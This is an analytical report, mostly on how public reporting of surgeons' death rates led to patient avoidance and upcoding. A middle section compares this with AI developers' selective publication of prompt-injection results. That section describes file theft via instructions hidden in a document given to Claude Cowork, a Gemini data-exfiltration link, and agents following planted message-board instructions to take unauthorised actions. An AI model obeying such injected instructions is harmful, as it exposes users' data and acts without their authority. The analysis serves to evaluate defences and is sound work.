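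Burack also compares high-risk bypass patients with patients who had an aortic dissection, a tear in the body's main artery, for which the state didn't publish surgeons' results. Surgeons treated a significantly higher share of the bypass patients without an operation. But a patient with a dissection may die within days without surgery, so a surgeon has good medical reasons to operate on that patient and not on the bypass patient.

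Doctors who perform angioplasty gave similar answers once their own results became public. Robeznieks (2005) reported that almost 80% of the doctors who answered a New York survey agreed that published death rates had influenced their decisions about high-risk patients. *Public reporting of PCI operator outcomes* (Kelham, Wragg and Jones, 2019) cites a later survey in New York and Massachusetts, in which almost two-thirds of respondents admitted avoiding the procedure at least twice because a bad result might damage their figures.

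Doctors may be less reliable when they describe their colleagues. In 2000, before anyone had published results for named hospitals or surgeons in Britain, the BBC programme *Newsnight* surveyed British heart surgeons. *Has the publication of cardiac surgery outcome data been associated with changes* (Bridgewater, Grayson and colleagues, 2007) reports that 90% thought surgeons were already avoiding high-risk cases in anticipation of publication, and only 6% thought the available methods adjusted accurately for risk. British records later showed little sign of this avoidance.

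Surgeons may also have turned away some groups more often than others. Bridgewater and colleagues cite evidence that racial and ethnic disparities widened after reporting began, a question that Werner and colleagues studied in New York in 2005. This may be because surgeons who suspected hidden risks relied on crude signs of them, such as poverty or race. If so, patients could be turned away even when their own risk was no higher than average.

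### Angioplasty in states with and without reporting

New York began reporting angioplasty deaths in the 1990s and Massachusetts in 2003. Many other states never did, so researchers could again compare states with and without reporting.

Moscucci and colleagues (2005) compared angioplasty patients in New York with those in Michigan, which had no public reporting. *The impact of Public Reporting on clinical outcomes* (Campanella, Vukovic and colleagues, 2016) summarises the results. In New York 0.83% of patients died in hospital, against 1.54% in Michigan, but the difference disappeared after the researchers adjusted for patients' other illnesses. New York's doctors were treating healthier patients, although the two states might have differed in that respect before reporting began.

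Joynt and colleagues (2012) compared Massachusetts before and after reporting began. They used Medicare records of people admitted with heart attacks from 2002 to 2010, so their data, like Dranove's, included patients who never had the procedure. According to Campanella and colleagues, 40.6% of heart-attack patients in Massachusetts had an angioplasty before reporting, compared with 41.8% in states without reporting. Afterwards the figures were 41.1% and 45.6%. The rate in Massachusetts rose by only half a point, while the rate in the other states rose by nearly four points.

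Joynt and colleagues found no overall difference in deaths among heart-attack patients between reporting and non-reporting states. Perhaps the procedures that weren't done would have helped little, in which case some of the caution was sensible. It's also possible that some patients died for lack of treatment, but too few to change the average noticeably.

The difference in treatment was largest for the sickest people. Apolito and colleagues (2008) studied heart attacks complicated by cardiogenic shock, in which the heart becomes too weak to supply the body with blood. *Association between Public Reporting of Outcomes and the Use of Mechanical Circulatory Support* (Singh, Mendirichaga and colleagues, 2019) cites that study and Joynt's as evidence that such patients were less likely to get an angioplasty in states with public reporting. A refusal probably matters most for these patients, because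 many will die without treatment. New York later removed shock patients from its published figures.

Singh and colleagues studied a different treatment for shock, pumps and other devices that support a failing heart. They compared the reporting states, New York and Massachusetts, with five other northeastern states from 2005 to 2011. Among matched patients, 32.2% received this support in the reporting states and 36.4% in the others. Deaths in hospital were more common in the reporting states, but not among patients whose shock followed a heart attack.

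Singh and colleagues' result deserves less weight than Joynt's because they had no data from before reporting began, and New York's hospitals may have used fewer devices for other reasons. The size of the effect is also uncertain because it depends heavily on the choice of statistical model. The two percentages imply that the odds of receiving support were about 17% lower in the reporting states, but after further statistical adjustment Singh and colleagues estimated that they were 50% lower.

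Perhaps the most telling comparison is within Massachusetts, where McCabe and colleagues (2013) studied hospitals that the state had publicly identified as having too many angioplasty deaths. Campanella and colleagues report that the predicted death rate of those hospitals' patients then fell by 18% relative to other hospitals in the state. Either the hospitals had become choosier, or other doctors had stopped sending them difficult patients. If the hospitals were being choosier, they were refusing patients whose higher risk the risk adjustment already accounted for, which again suggests that doctors didn't trust the adjustment.

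### The evidence from New York that access improved

*The effects of New York's bypass surgery provider profiling* (Peterson, DeLong and colleagues, 1998) used Medicare data to test critics' suggestion that New York was sending its risky patients to neighbouring states. The share of elderly New Yorkers who had their bypass in another state instead fell from 12.5% in 1987 to 11.3% in 1992. Elderly heart-attack patients in New York also became more likely to get a bypass.

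The share of bypass patients who died within 30 days fell by 33% in New York, compared with 19% nationally, and by 1992 New York had the lowest risk-adjusted death rate of any state. Peterson and colleagues also found that the patients' risk before surgery had been rising.

This is serious evidence against large-scale avoidance, but less of it conflicts with Dranove's findings than first appears. Both teams found that the average heart-attack patient became more likely to have a bypass. When Dranove and colleagues divided patients by how much time they had previously spent in hospital, they found this increase only in the healthier group. Average access can therefore rise even if surgeons or hospitals refuse some of the sickest patients.

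The two teams disagree about whether bypass patients were getting sicker or healthier. They used different measures of risk, and Peterson's data stopped in 1992, soon after New York first released figures for named surgeons. According to California Healthline's *CARDIAC CARE*, Peterson and colleagues warned that surgeons might have changed their practice since 1992 and that the results might not apply to patients under 65.

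Their findings on deaths have a separate weakness, which is that they include only people who had surgery.

### What happens when researchers count only treated patients

Suppose 1,000 people could have a bypass. Of these, 800 are fairly healthy and have a 2% chance of dying after surgery. The other 200 are frail, with a 20% chance of dying if they have surgery and a 30% chance if they don't.

| | Surgeons accept everyone | Surgeons refuse the frail |
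|---|---|---|
| Operations | 1,000 | 800 |
| Deaths after surgery | 56 | 16 |
| Death rate after surgery | 5.6% | 2.0% |
| Deaths among those refused | 0 | 60 |
| Deaths among all 1,000 | 56 | 76 |

The surgical death rate falls by almost two-thirds while 20 more people die. Good risk adjustment would stop the surgeons from getting credit for the lower rate, but it would still leave out the 60 people who died without an operation.

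Dranove and colleagues showed that this matters in practice by rerunning their analysis on bypass patients alone. In that group, report cards appeared to reduce deaths within a year by about one percentage point, close to the benefit that Peterson and colleagues had found. Sick patients appeared to benefit, even though sick heart-attack patients as a whole had done worse in the same insurance records. Dranove and colleagues conclude that the surgical death rate fell because surgeons were operating on healthier people.

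Researchers studying selective testing of AI agents would face a similar problem, because they couldn't see the attacks that a developer left out. The nearest equivalent to the heart-attack patients would be attacks that outsiders had collected without regard to any developer's results. If an agent did much better against its developer's attacks than against the outsiders' attacks, the developer might have chosen easy ones.

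### Britain

The British studies mostly found no avoidance, but two of the three counted only treated patients.

Bridgewater and colleagues examined 25,730 first-time bypass operations by 30 surgeons in northwest England from 1997 to 2005. They divided the period at 2001, when a company first published death rates for named hospitals. The number of high-risk patients who had surgery rose from 449 to 547 a year, or from 14.1% to 16.8% of the total. The share at very high risk stayed about the same. The death rate fell from 2.4% in the first year to 1.8% in the last, although the predicted rate rose from 3.0% to 3.5%.

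A rise in high-risk operations is consistent with nobody avoiding them, but it could also happen while surgeons refused a larger share of patients. For example, if cardiologists had referred 500 high-risk patients a year before 2001 and 700 afterwards, surgeons would have gone from refusing 10% of them to refusing 22%. Bridgewater and colleagues had no data on referrals and acknowledge that surgeons may have carefully selected the patients they accepted. They also found that two serious risk factors, previous bypass surgery and a very weak heart, had become less common among the patients. Several of the researchers were surgeons whose own results were in the study.

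This was also a mild test, because British surgeons had much less to fear than New York's. *Factors which influence the cardiac surgeon's decision not to operate on patients* says that the surgeons' professional society at first published only whether each surgeon met its standard. To meet it, a surgeon's death rate had to be within the 99.99% confidence interval around the national average, which is so wide that a few unlucky deaths would hardly ever make a surgeon fail. The *Guardian* published named surgeons' death rates in March 2005, just as the study period ended.

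The second study limited to treated patients covered more than 120,000 people who had angioplasty in London from 2005 to 2015. Britain began publishing results for individual angioplasty doctors in 2012. Kelham and colleagues report that patients became older and sicker over the period, with more cases of shock and cardiac arrest, and that deaths within 30 days fell by 35% after publication began. They found no evidence that doctors were avoiding risky patients, but these data would also leave out any patients the doctors refused.

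The third study avoids this weakness. *Effect of public reporting of surgeons' outcomes on patient selection* (Vallance, Fearnhead and colleagues, 2018) examined surgery for bowel cancer in England, where publication of named surgeons' death rates began in June 2013. English hospitals must report every new diagnosis of the disease to a national audit, so the researchers could follow 111,431 patients from diagnosis, whether or not they had an operation.

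| Bowel cancer in England | Before publication | After publication |
|---|---|---|
| Patients who had major surgery | 63.3% | 63.2% |
| Surgery that was urgent or an emergency, and so didn't count | 15.5% | 15.6% |
| Predicted death rate, planned surgery | 2.7% | 2.7% |
| Actual death rate within 90 days, planned surgery | 2.8% | 2.1% |

If surgeons had refused many risky patients, the share having surgery and the predicted death rate of those who had it should both have fallen, but neither changed. With this many patients, the figures would be compatible with a fall of at most about 0.7 percentage points in the share having surgery. Surgeons also didn't send more patients to other hospitals. The actual death rate fell faster after publication than before, but deaths after emergency surgery, which the published figures left out, didn't fall.

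Vallance and colleagues found one change that could suggest avoidance: the share of surgical patients whose cancer had spread fell from 9.6% to 7.2%. They attribute this to a general change in treatment, because surgeons in other countries were also operating on fewer such patients.

Their study is the best evidence that publication need not lead to selection, though it had no comparison group outside England and followed patients for less than two years after publication began. The type of disease probably matters too, because refusing to operate is harder to justify for bowel cancer than for heart disease. A heart surgeon who refuses a patient can often recommend drugs or an angioplasty, while many people with bowel cancer have no comparable alternative to surgery.

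### Deaths across all the schemes

The 2016 review by Campanella and colleagues is the broadest attempt to measure whether public reporting helps patients. Of its 27 studies, 14 reported a benefit, nine found no significant effect, three had mixed results and one, by Dranove and colleagues, found harm. Ten had enough data on deaths to combine, and across them the risk of death was 15% lower with public reporting than without it (95% confidence interval 8% to 21%).

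The results behind that average varied widely. Campanella and colleagues estimated that 99% of the variation between studies reflected real differences rather than chance, which is understandable because the studies included both heart surgery in New York and pneumonia in Ohio. They rated the quality of the evidence as low. In before-and-after studies, deaths may have fallen because medicine was improving. The four studies that compared different hospitals over the same period found a smaller reduction, of 9%.

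The average is also weak evidence of selection, because deaths among treated patients fall both when care improves and when doctors turn away sicker patients. Some of the ten studies counted only treated patients, while others counted everyone with a disease. The review's scoring can also hide selection entirely. Campanella and colleagues listed McCabe's study of Massachusetts as showing no effect, although the named hospitals had ended up with much healthier patients.

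Some of the real improvement may not have required publication. In Ontario, deaths after bypass surgery fell by 29% when hospitals began to receive confidential reports on their results, but did not fall further when the reports became public.

### How strong the case is

Some American doctors almost certainly refused some patients because of published death rates. Surgeons and cardiologists said so in several surveys, and the best comparisons between states also suggest it. No single study is conclusive. Surveys can't measure how much treatment patients lost, and insurance records can't show why a doctor decided against a procedure. Because these weaknesses differ, the two kinds of evidence are unlikely to be misleading in the same direction.

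The average effect was probably modest. Illness severity among bypass patients fell by about 4% or 5%, partly because surgeons operated on a larger number of healthy people. The effect seems to have been larger for patients in shock. It is unclear whether selection outweighed the benefits of report cards, because the main evidence that it did comes from one study of the first few years of report cards in two states.

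The difference between America and Britain is harder to explain. Kelham and colleagues suggest that doctors in the National Health Service feel less pressure because they don't compete for patients in the same way, but they also note that someone who needs an urgent angioplasty rarely gets to choose the doctor in either country. The forgiving standard for British heart surgeons may have mattered more, but it can't explain the bowel cancer results, because England published bowel cancer surgeons' adjusted death rates by name.

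Another possibility is that British heart surgeons had less to lose from difficult cases because their risk score overestimated risk. Bridgewater and colleagues note that critics accused the usual British score of this. By the end of the period, deaths in their own data were about half what the score predicted. If the score also overestimated risk for the sickest patients, taking them would have made a surgeon look better, as in the example of a 50% risk scored as 60%. Nobody seems to have tested whether this affected surgeons' choices, and most of those who answered the *Newsnight* survey clearly didn't expect the adjustment to favour them.

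## Narrower scope: the products and settings left out of the figure

A developer can leave a whole product, setting or model out of the figure with a single decision, whereas surgeons who avoided risky patients had to refuse them one at a time.

### The best-defended surface

The easiest way to narrow the scope is to test an agent only where it does well. Results for Claude Opus 4.6, which Anthropic released in February 2026, varied widely by setting. According to VentureBeat, all attacks on it in a coding environment failed across 200 attempts, even without safeguards. When the same model operated a computer's graphical interface with thinking on, a single attempt succeeded 17.8% of the time, and within 200 attempts attackers succeeded in 78.6% of the scenarios. Safeguards lowered that only to 57.1%. Anthropic published all of these figures, but the bare mandate would have allowed it to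 publish only the coding result.

OpenAI's results for GPT-5.6 Sol also varied by surface. The security company NeuralTrust reports a robustness score of 1.000 for connectors, which link an agent to services such as email, but 0.910 for function calling, in which the model sends commands to other software. If the score is the share of attacks that fail, none of the attacks on connectors succeeded, while about 9% of those on function calling did.

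The surface with the lowest attack success rate can change from one model to the next. For Opus 4.6 it was coding. For Opus 4.8, with safeguards and thinking on, attackers succeeded in 2.09% of coding attempts but only 0.5% of browser attempts. A developer that always reported its best surface would have had to switch from coding to the browser between February and May, and a careful reader might have noticed the switch.

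Naming the product doesn't settle the figure's scope, because one product can be attacked in several ways. The 0.5% browser rate applies to two Anthropic products, Claude in Chrome and Claude Cowork. But days after Cowork launched, researchers at the security firm PromptArmor found a way to steal files by hiding instructions in a document and putting it in a folder that the user had connected to the agent. Even a very thorough browser test would have missed this attack, which worked on Opus 4.5, then Anthropic's most capable model.

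### The product and the bare model

If a developer publishes only the attack success rate measured with its own safeguards, the figure doesn't describe agents that other businesses build on the bare model, because those agents don't get the safeguards.

OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports Astra's attack success rate only with safeguards on. Gray Swan tested the model using 1,810 attacks across coding, tool use and computer use. The estimated attack success rate was 8.5% with 15 attempts per scenario, compared with 27.0% for the older GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI doesn't say whether GPT-5.6 Sol also had safeguards. If it didn't, some of the improvement may have come from the safeguards rather than the model. NeuralTrust warned companies building agents on GPT-5.6 that OpenAI's protections run on OpenAI's servers, so they would have to build equivalent controls themselves.

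Meta published attack success rates for its safeguards rather than for a product. It ran LlamaFirewall, a package of filters and monitors, on AgentDojo's 97 simulated tasks and cut the attack success rate from 17.6% to 1.75%, according to VentureBeat. This result is useful to a company choosing filters, but it doesn't measure how often attackers would hijack a Meta agent in real use. Anyone who downloads one of Meta's open models can also run it without LlamaFirewall.

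### Weaker and older models

A developer could also test only its best model. In Anthropic's browser test without safeguards, attackers succeeded in 50.7% of attempts against Sonnet 4.6, 31.5% against Opus 4.8 and 5.9% against Mythos Preview. If Anthropic had published only the 5.9%, the figure would have been accurate but useless to customers, because nobody could buy Mythos Preview at the time.

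OpenAI left a smaller gap. For its cheaper models, GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna, it reported results from its own automated injection test but none from Gray Swan. The automated test suggests that the choice of model makes a large difference. In September 2026, Astra resisted 99.79% of indirect attacks, which come in outside content rather than the user's own messages. *GPT-6 Sol Scores 97.13% on Indirect Injection Defense* (Cross, 2026) reports that Sol resisted 97.13% in October. If OpenAI used the same test both times, attacks on Sol succeeded about 14 times as often (2.87% against 0.21%). A company that processes thousands of emails a day would probably choose the cheaper model, so many users might need the outside test results that OpenAI did not report.

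Users can also end up with an older model they didn't choose. Mowshowitz explains in *Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5* that when Anthropic's filters flag a request to Fable 5, the older Opus 4.8 takes over. The Decoder reported that on Gray Swan's benchmark, the attack success rate with 15 attempts was 2.8% for Fable 5 and 5.5% for Opus 4.8, which by that measure makes Opus 4.8 about twice as easy to hijack.

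Leaving out a model is sometimes reasonable. Fable 5 and Mythos 5 are the same underlying model with different safeguards, and Anthropic applied its agent safety results for Mythos 5 to Fable 5. Gray Swan's results support this, since the rate for Mythos 5 was 2.6%, almost the same as for Fable 5.

### Attacks defined as out of scope

A developer can test every product and still exclude some attacks through the definition it chooses. With Opus 4.6, Anthropic stopped reporting direct injection, arguing that indirect injection is the greater threat to businesses. VentureBeat found the argument sound but noted that the change made results harder to compare from year to year.

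A harder case is an OpenAI test in which agents doing a browsing task could find a simulated message board with instructions to behave improperly, for example by disclosing private information. In runs where the model found the board, GPT-5.6 Sol carried out the unauthorised action 52% of the time, GPT-6 Sol 11% and Astra never. An instruction planted in something an agent reads would normally count as a prompt injection, but OpenAI reports this test in its alignment chapter, as engagement with messages from other agents. The chapter covering prompt injection is in the same document, so OpenAI wasn't hiding the result. OpenAI repeatedly revised the test to provoke this behaviour, so 11% is not an estimate for ordinary use. But if a law required an "injection" figure, OpenAI could leave out the 11% by keeping the test under its present heading.

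Attacks that need the user's help are also hard to classify. *Gemini Agent Security Risks*, by the security company Adversa AI, describes how Google's Gemini could display a link that would send private data to an attacker if the user clicked on it. Google had blocked a version that used an image and needed no click, but it had only acknowledged the link version, not fixed it. A developer could argue that the user was at fault for clicking, or for agreeing when an agent asked for permission to do something harmful. Simon Willison, who coined the term "prompt injection", has argued that it isn't fair to expect ordinary users to spot suspicious actions, and on that view both cases should count as successful attacks.

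### Giving the agent less to do

A developer can also narrow the scope by restricting the agent itself, which may make users safer. Adversa AI lists three conditions an injection needs to steal data: the agent reads untrusted content, has access to private data and can send information out. Removing any one of them blocks the theft even if the agent still obeys the attacker. For example, an agent that can read email but can't send anything out can't forward a login code. Restricting the agent this way leaves less to test because less can go wrong. Similarly, a surgeon may be right to decline an operation that would probably do a frail patient more harm than good.

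However, the published rate could be the same whether the developer removes a feature or only leaves it out of the test. Suppose attackers send 1,000 injections a year to each of a developer's two agents, and 2% succeed against the browser agent and 10% against the email agent.

| | Published rate | Successful attacks a year |
|---|---|---|
| Email agent offered and tested | 6% | 120 |
| Email agent offered but not tested | 2% | 120 |
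| Email agent withdrawn, and its users go without | 2% | 20 |
| Email agent withdrawn, and its users switch to a rival with a 15% rate | 2% | 170 |

Withdrawing the email agent prevents 100 successful attacks if people stop using email agents, but causes 50 more if they switch to a less secure one. Refusing a patient can likewise increase harm if the alternative treatment is worse. Users also lose whatever the email agent did for them, which an attack success rate doesn't measure.

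A restriction can leave a feature in place. OpenAI gives its agents a policy on when they must ask the user for approval, such as before some purchases. In simulated office work, this policy cut GPT-5.6 Sol's rate of unauthorised transactions from 38.0% to 7.4%. Astra was already more careful, and its overall rate of harmful outcomes fell only from 3.4% to 3.0%. These tests used ambiguous instructions and confusing permissions, not injections, so they are indirect evidence. Still, an agent that has to ask before it pays also gives the user a chance to stop a hijacked payment. The policy is on by default, so the lower rates are more relevant to most users.

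### What the four developers publish

When VentureBeat compared the four companies in spring 2026, Anthropic had published attack success rates for four surfaces (tool use, coding, computer use and the browser), OpenAI for one (connectors) and Google for none. Meta had published figures only for its safeguards.

OpenAI has changed the most since then. By August it had added injection results to its GPT-5.6 card, including worse results for attacks that arrived through tools and external content, according to TechRepublic's *OpenAI’s GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks* (2026). In September it dropped its older tests of connectors, search and function calling from the Astra card because recent models had "saturated" them, scoring too close to perfect for the tests to be informative. OpenAI's *GPT-Red* (2026), which introduces the company's automated attacker, reports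 the same problem with commonly used robustness tests.

This explanation is convincing for connectors, where GPT-5.6 Sol scored 1.000, but less so for function calling, where it had scored 0.910 only ten weeks earlier. Astra may well have come close to 1.000, but OpenAI didn't publish its score. However, OpenAI also added the Gray Swan test, on which Astra's 8.5% looks worse than a near-perfect score on an old test would have. That is some evidence that OpenAI wasn't choosing tests to flatter the model.

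OpenAI also tested dots, its always-on agents, separately. It sent 166 malicious emails, mixed in with 334 harmless ones, to each of 100 simulated inboxes, and none of the attacks succeeded. In another test, an automated attacker revised its emails in response to the agent's behaviour and failed in all 2,638 attempts. Human testers found weaknesses, which OpenAI describes as often difficult to reproduce. OpenAI changed its approval policy in response but gave no success rate for the human attacks, so the only rates for dots come from tests in which every attack failed. There may be an innocent reason for the omission, because human testers tend to explore and change direction, and a percentage of their attempts might not mean much.

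Anthropic has kept its broad coverage. It reported that Opus 5, released in July, improved most on prompt injection in coding, computer use and browser use. *Fable and Mythos 5.2* (Mowshowitz, 2026) notes that Anthropic's card for Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2, released in November, again has a section on injection in agents.

Google has published much less in its model cards, the equivalent of system cards. For Gemini 3 it described "increased resistance" to injection without giving a rate. Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3.1 Pro Model Card* refers readers to the previous model's card for its evaluation approach and known limitations. Fortune (2025) reported that Google had released Gemini 2.5 Pro without a model card, despite earlier pledges to publish such reports. Google does test for injection, and it published the results of adaptive attacks on Gemini 2.5 separately. Gemini 4 Argon, available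 to developers since October 2026, adds real-time screening, according to Future AGI's *Breaking Gemini (Defender's View)*. It is unclear whether Google has published an injection rate for it.

| Developer | Results | Gaps |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Opus 4.8: four surfaces, with and without safeguards. Opus 5: coding, computer use and browser | Email and local files as separate surfaces |
| OpenAI | GPT-6 Astra: automated tests, and Gray Swan's combined rate for coding, tool use and computer use. Dots: email | Gray Swan's rate for Astra without safeguards, and any Gray Swan rate for GPT-6 Sol and Luna |
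| Google | Gemini 3: increased resistance, with no rate | A rate for any surface |
| Meta | LlamaFirewall: simulated tasks, with and without safeguards | A rate for any Meta agent |

Some of these gaps may already have closed, since Anthropic has released Fable 5.2 and OpenAI has released GPT-6.2. Both companies have also begun to report results from the same outside tester, Gray Swan, which measured attack success rates with 15 attempts of 2.0% for Opus 5 and 8.5% for Astra. These rates may not be fully comparable, because the attacks and safeguards could differ, but they are much more comparable than the two companies' figures were in spring.

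### The 2025 AI Agent Index

Many agents come from companies other than these four. In *The 2025 AI Agent Index*, Staufer, Feng and colleagues (2026) documented 30 agents that were publicly available at the end of 2025. They started with 95 candidates and kept general-purpose agents that could plan and use tools with little supervision. Each agent also had to attract heavy public interest or come from a developer that was prominent or worth at least $1 billion. The final list had 12 chat applications, five browser agents and 13 systems for automating business tasks.

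The researchers recorded 45 facts about each agent from public documents and correspondence with developers. They found no public information for 135 of the 240 entries on safety (56%), compared with 17% of all 1,350 entries. Safety evaluations of the agent itself were public for only four of the 30 agents, and developers disclosed no internal safety results for 25.

A developer with an empty entry may still have run tests. Staufer and colleagues didn't test the agents. They gave companies four weeks to correct the record, but only four companies provided substantive comments. They also counted only information about the agent, not the model inside it. Nearly all the agents ran on GPT, Claude or Gemini models, so an agent with no safety results of its own might use a model with a published injection rate.

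The model developer's rate would be a poor substitute because it doesn't describe the product that people use. The company that built the agent may have added good filters, or it may have connected the model to a payment system and added no safeguards. The Index covers safety information in general, not just injection, and its cut-off date was before any of the 2026 system cards.

### Other explanations for the gaps

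Developers left these gaps when no law required them to publish injection rates, so a mandate can't have caused them. The gaps also don't prove that anyone is hiding bad results. Testing costs money, and the number of tests grows quickly. Testing three models on four surfaces, with safeguards on and off, takes 24 tests. Methods are also immature, as there is no industry standard and a test can become too easy within months.

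Security is another possible reason. OpenAI writes internal reports on its safeguards and publishes only summaries, partly to keep useful details from attackers. This is a good reason to withhold the attacks, but a weaker reason to withhold a success rate.

Developers' system cards include quite a few bad results, which is evidence that they don't publish only good news. Anthropic stated that Opus 4.8 had done worse than Opus 4.7 on coding. OpenAI published connector scores of 0.998 for GPT-5.4 and 0.963 for GPT-5.5, though it didn't call the drop a regression. Some bad results are easy to publish because they make a newer model look good, as the 27.0% for GPT-5.6 Sol did for Astra. Anthropic's coding result is stronger evidence because it made the company's newest model look worse than the one it was replacing.

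But these examples come from the two companies that publish the most. A company that tested its email agent, disliked the result and said nothing would look the same from outside as one that never ran the test. Outsiders could partly tell them apart by testing the missing surfaces themselves. If agents regularly did worse there than on the surfaces their developers had reported, deliberate omission would become more likely, although the gap might also arise because developers work hardest on the surfaces they measure.

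The 2026 system cards would also be a useful baseline if publication became mandatory. If Anthropic then published results for only one surface instead of four, it could hardly blame immature methods, because it had already run and published tests on the other three.

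## Did recorded risk change, and could declared attack difficulty change too?

If published figures are adjusted for attack difficulty, a developer that tests every product with hard attacks could still improve its figure by rating those attacks as more difficult. The equivalent in hospitals is upcoding, in which staff record more illness so that the risk model predicts more deaths.

Suppose six of a surgeon's 200 patients die, when the state's model predicted five deaths. If 3% of patients die statewide, the surgeon's risk-adjusted rate is 6 ÷ 5 × 3%, or 3.6%. The hospital then records more of the same patients' illnesses, and the model predicts seven deaths. The adjusted rate drops to 6 ÷ 7 × 3%, or 2.6%. This moves the surgeon from worse than the state average to better than it, even though the patients' treatment was the same.

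A hospital can raise its patients' recorded risk without inventing a disease. In the model Massachusetts used for bypass operations in 2002, recording an operation as urgent instead of elective multiplied the patient's predicted odds of dying by about 2.5. A patient's predicted chance of death would rise from 2% to about 5%, so relabelling 68 such patients would add the two expected deaths. Doctors can honestly disagree about which operations are urgent, so this kind of upcoding is hard to prove.

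Other entries are easier to judge. A review of published hospital outcomes by Britain's Office of Health Economics (OHE, 2004) cites a case in which the default age was 115 for patients with unrecorded details. This improved the risk-adjusted score, presumably because the predicted risk of death is high at that age.

### New York's recorded risk rose by about a third

The best-known dispute about upcoding concerns the first years of New York's report card. Hannan and colleagues (1994) studied all 57,187 patients in the state who had bypass surgery without another heart operation from 1989 to 1992. The share who died in hospital fell 21%, from 3.52% to 2.78%, while the risk-adjusted rate fell 41%, from 4.17% to 2.45%. Hannan and colleagues attribute the difference to patients becoming sicker on average, and conclude that surgeons reduced deaths while taking on harder cases.

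The same four figures show how much the patients' recorded risk rose. Under the report-card formula, the actual rate divided by the adjusted rate equals the expected rate divided by the overall rate. That ratio was 0.84 in 1989 (3.52 ÷ 4.17) and 1.13 in 1992 (2.78 ÷ 2.45). If Hannan and colleagues used one model for all four years, the average patient's predicted risk of death rose by about 34% in three years.

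Between 1989 and 1991, the share of bypass patients with chronic lung disease in the state's records rose from about 7% to about 17%, and the share with congestive heart failure rose from about 2% to about 8%. Green and Wintfeld (1995), in *Report Cards on Cardiac Surgeons*, doubted that patients had changed so quickly and argued that some of the improvement in adjusted death rates came from changes in recording. OHE lists their finding as an example of misrepresentation, a category that also covers creative accounting and fraud.

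How much of the improvement could recording explain? It depends on how much of the 34% rise was real.

| What happened to patients' true risk | Fall in the death rate after correct adjustment |
|---|---|
| It rose by the full 34% | 41% |
| It rose by half as much | 33% |
| It did not change | 21% |
| It fell by 5% | 17% |

So if patients were no healthier in 1992 than in 1989, recording accounts for at most about half of the adjusted improvement. The last row allows for Dranove and colleagues' finding that bypass patients became relatively healthier. They didn't measure the risk of death, so the 5% is only an illustration.

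Peterson and colleagues also found that the raw death rate in New York fell. Upcoding can't explain that fall, because it changes only the number of expected deaths. The surgery, the choice of patients or both had improved.

### More complete records, or exaggerated ones?

New York officials replied that hospitals had previously under-reported risk factors and were now recording them properly. The state had also changed some definitions as it refined the model. By this account, the 1992 figures were more accurate, and the 1989 figures should not have been trusted.

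Under-recording is common. *Public reporting of hospital outcomes based on administrative data* (Scott and Ward, 2006) cites Australian research in which hospital coders missed 11% of diabetes cases and every case of dementia. A hospital that began coding dementia carefully would therefore go from no recorded cases to many, without any dishonesty. But those were routine discharge records. New York collected its risk factors specifically for the report card, so its data probably had fewer gaps to begin with.

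*M.D.'s Describe Concerns About Public Release of Outcome Statistics* (Chassin, Hannan and DeBuono, 1996) reports that the state also audited samples of the hospitals' data against patients' medical records. The expected death rate calculated from the audited data did not differ significantly from the rate calculated from the data hospitals had submitted, but the state asked two hospitals to re-code some of their data.

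The audits are good evidence against widespread invention, but they are hard to reconcile with the state's own explanation, under-reporting. The first audit was in 1989, annual audits began in 1992, and Chassin and colleagues say all had similar results. If the 1989 submissions already matched the medical records, hospitals had left out little that the records contained. Under-reporting could then explain a 34% rise only if the records themselves had been incomplete, or if the 1989 sample was too small to reveal the problem.

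The medical records may well have changed. Once a diagnosis affected a surgeon's published rate, doctors had a reason to write "chronic lung disease" in the notes of a patient with a mild smoker's cough. An auditor who compared the submission with the notes would find that they agreed. The diagnosis might even be correct, since chronic lung disease can be mild. But the model's weights came from patients whose disease was bad enough for someone to record it when nothing depended on the record.

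To tell whether doctors were recording illness more fully or exaggerating it, researchers would need evidence that doctors' descriptions can't influence, such as breathing tests for lung function and blood tests for kidney function. If patients with recorded lung disease had much better breathing tests in 1991 than in 1989, doctors were applying the label more loosely. Researchers could also look at operations that the report card left out, where doctors had no published rate to protect. If lung disease became just as common in those patients' records, a general improvement in record-keeping is the likelier explanation.

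Insurance records from before the operation are the closest anyone has come to an independent measure of patients' risk, and they give mixed results. Dranove and colleagues' findings are hard to reconcile with a real 34% rise in risk, but Peterson and colleagues' findings suggest at least some increase.

Massachusetts provides another comparison, because it published no outcomes at the time. *Statewide quality improvement initiatives and mortality after cardiac surgery* (1997) compared the state's risk-adjusted death rates after bypass surgery in 1990, 1992 and 1994 with the decreases reported from New York and northern New England, and found declines of similar size. Massachusetts hospitals had no report card giving them a reason to record patients as sicker than they were, so the similar decline makes it more likely that much of New York's improvement was real, and less likely that publication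 caused it.

New York's hospitals probably recorded more illness because of the report card, and most of what they recorded probably had some basis in the patient's condition. But even if the added diagnoses were accurate, the change in recording would mislead a reader comparing 1989 with 1992.

When staff record a risk factor also matters. Suppose a patient arrives in fair health, goes into shock because the operation went badly, and dies. If the hospital lists shock as a risk factor, the model raises that patient's expected risk and the surgeon gets credit for a complication of the surgery. Pennsylvania tightened its rules for this or a similar reason. For its 1994–95 bypass report, the state agency PHC4 counted shock and acute kidney failure only if they occurred before the operation, and it required evidence from the medical record for shock, according to its *Research Methods and Results*.

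### What happens when every hospital records more

A state can refit its model each year, which removes the benefit of upcoding for hospitals as a group but disadvantages any hospital that doesn't upcode.

Suppose each hospital has 1,000 patients, of whom 100 have severe lung disease and 150 have a mild form. Ten of the severe cases die, as do 2% of everyone else, making 28 deaths in total. At first, hospitals record only the severe cases, so the model assigns a 10% risk to patients with recorded lung disease. Then one hospital starts recording the mild cases too. The model predicts 25 deaths among its 250 patients with recorded lung disease and 15 among the other 750, for a total of 40, although the actual number is still 28.

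If every other hospital follows, only 13 of each 250 patients with recorded lung disease die, so refitting the model lowers their predicted risk from 10% to 5.2%. Expected deaths return to 28. The model now underestimates deaths at a hospital that still records only its 100 severe cases, predicting about 5 among those patients and 18 among the rest.

| One hospital, 28 actual deaths | Expected deaths | Adjusted rate (overall rate 2.8%) |
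|---|---|---|
| Everyone records only severe cases | 28 | 2.8% |
| This hospital alone adds mild cases | 40 | 2.0% |
| Every hospital adds mild cases, and the state refits the model | 28 | 2.8% |
| Every hospital except this one adds mild cases, and the state refits | 23.2 | 3.4% |

The hospital in the last row has done nothing wrong, yet its rate is 20% higher than before. It would have to loosen its own recording to get back to average, so a hospital could end up upcoding only to protect itself.

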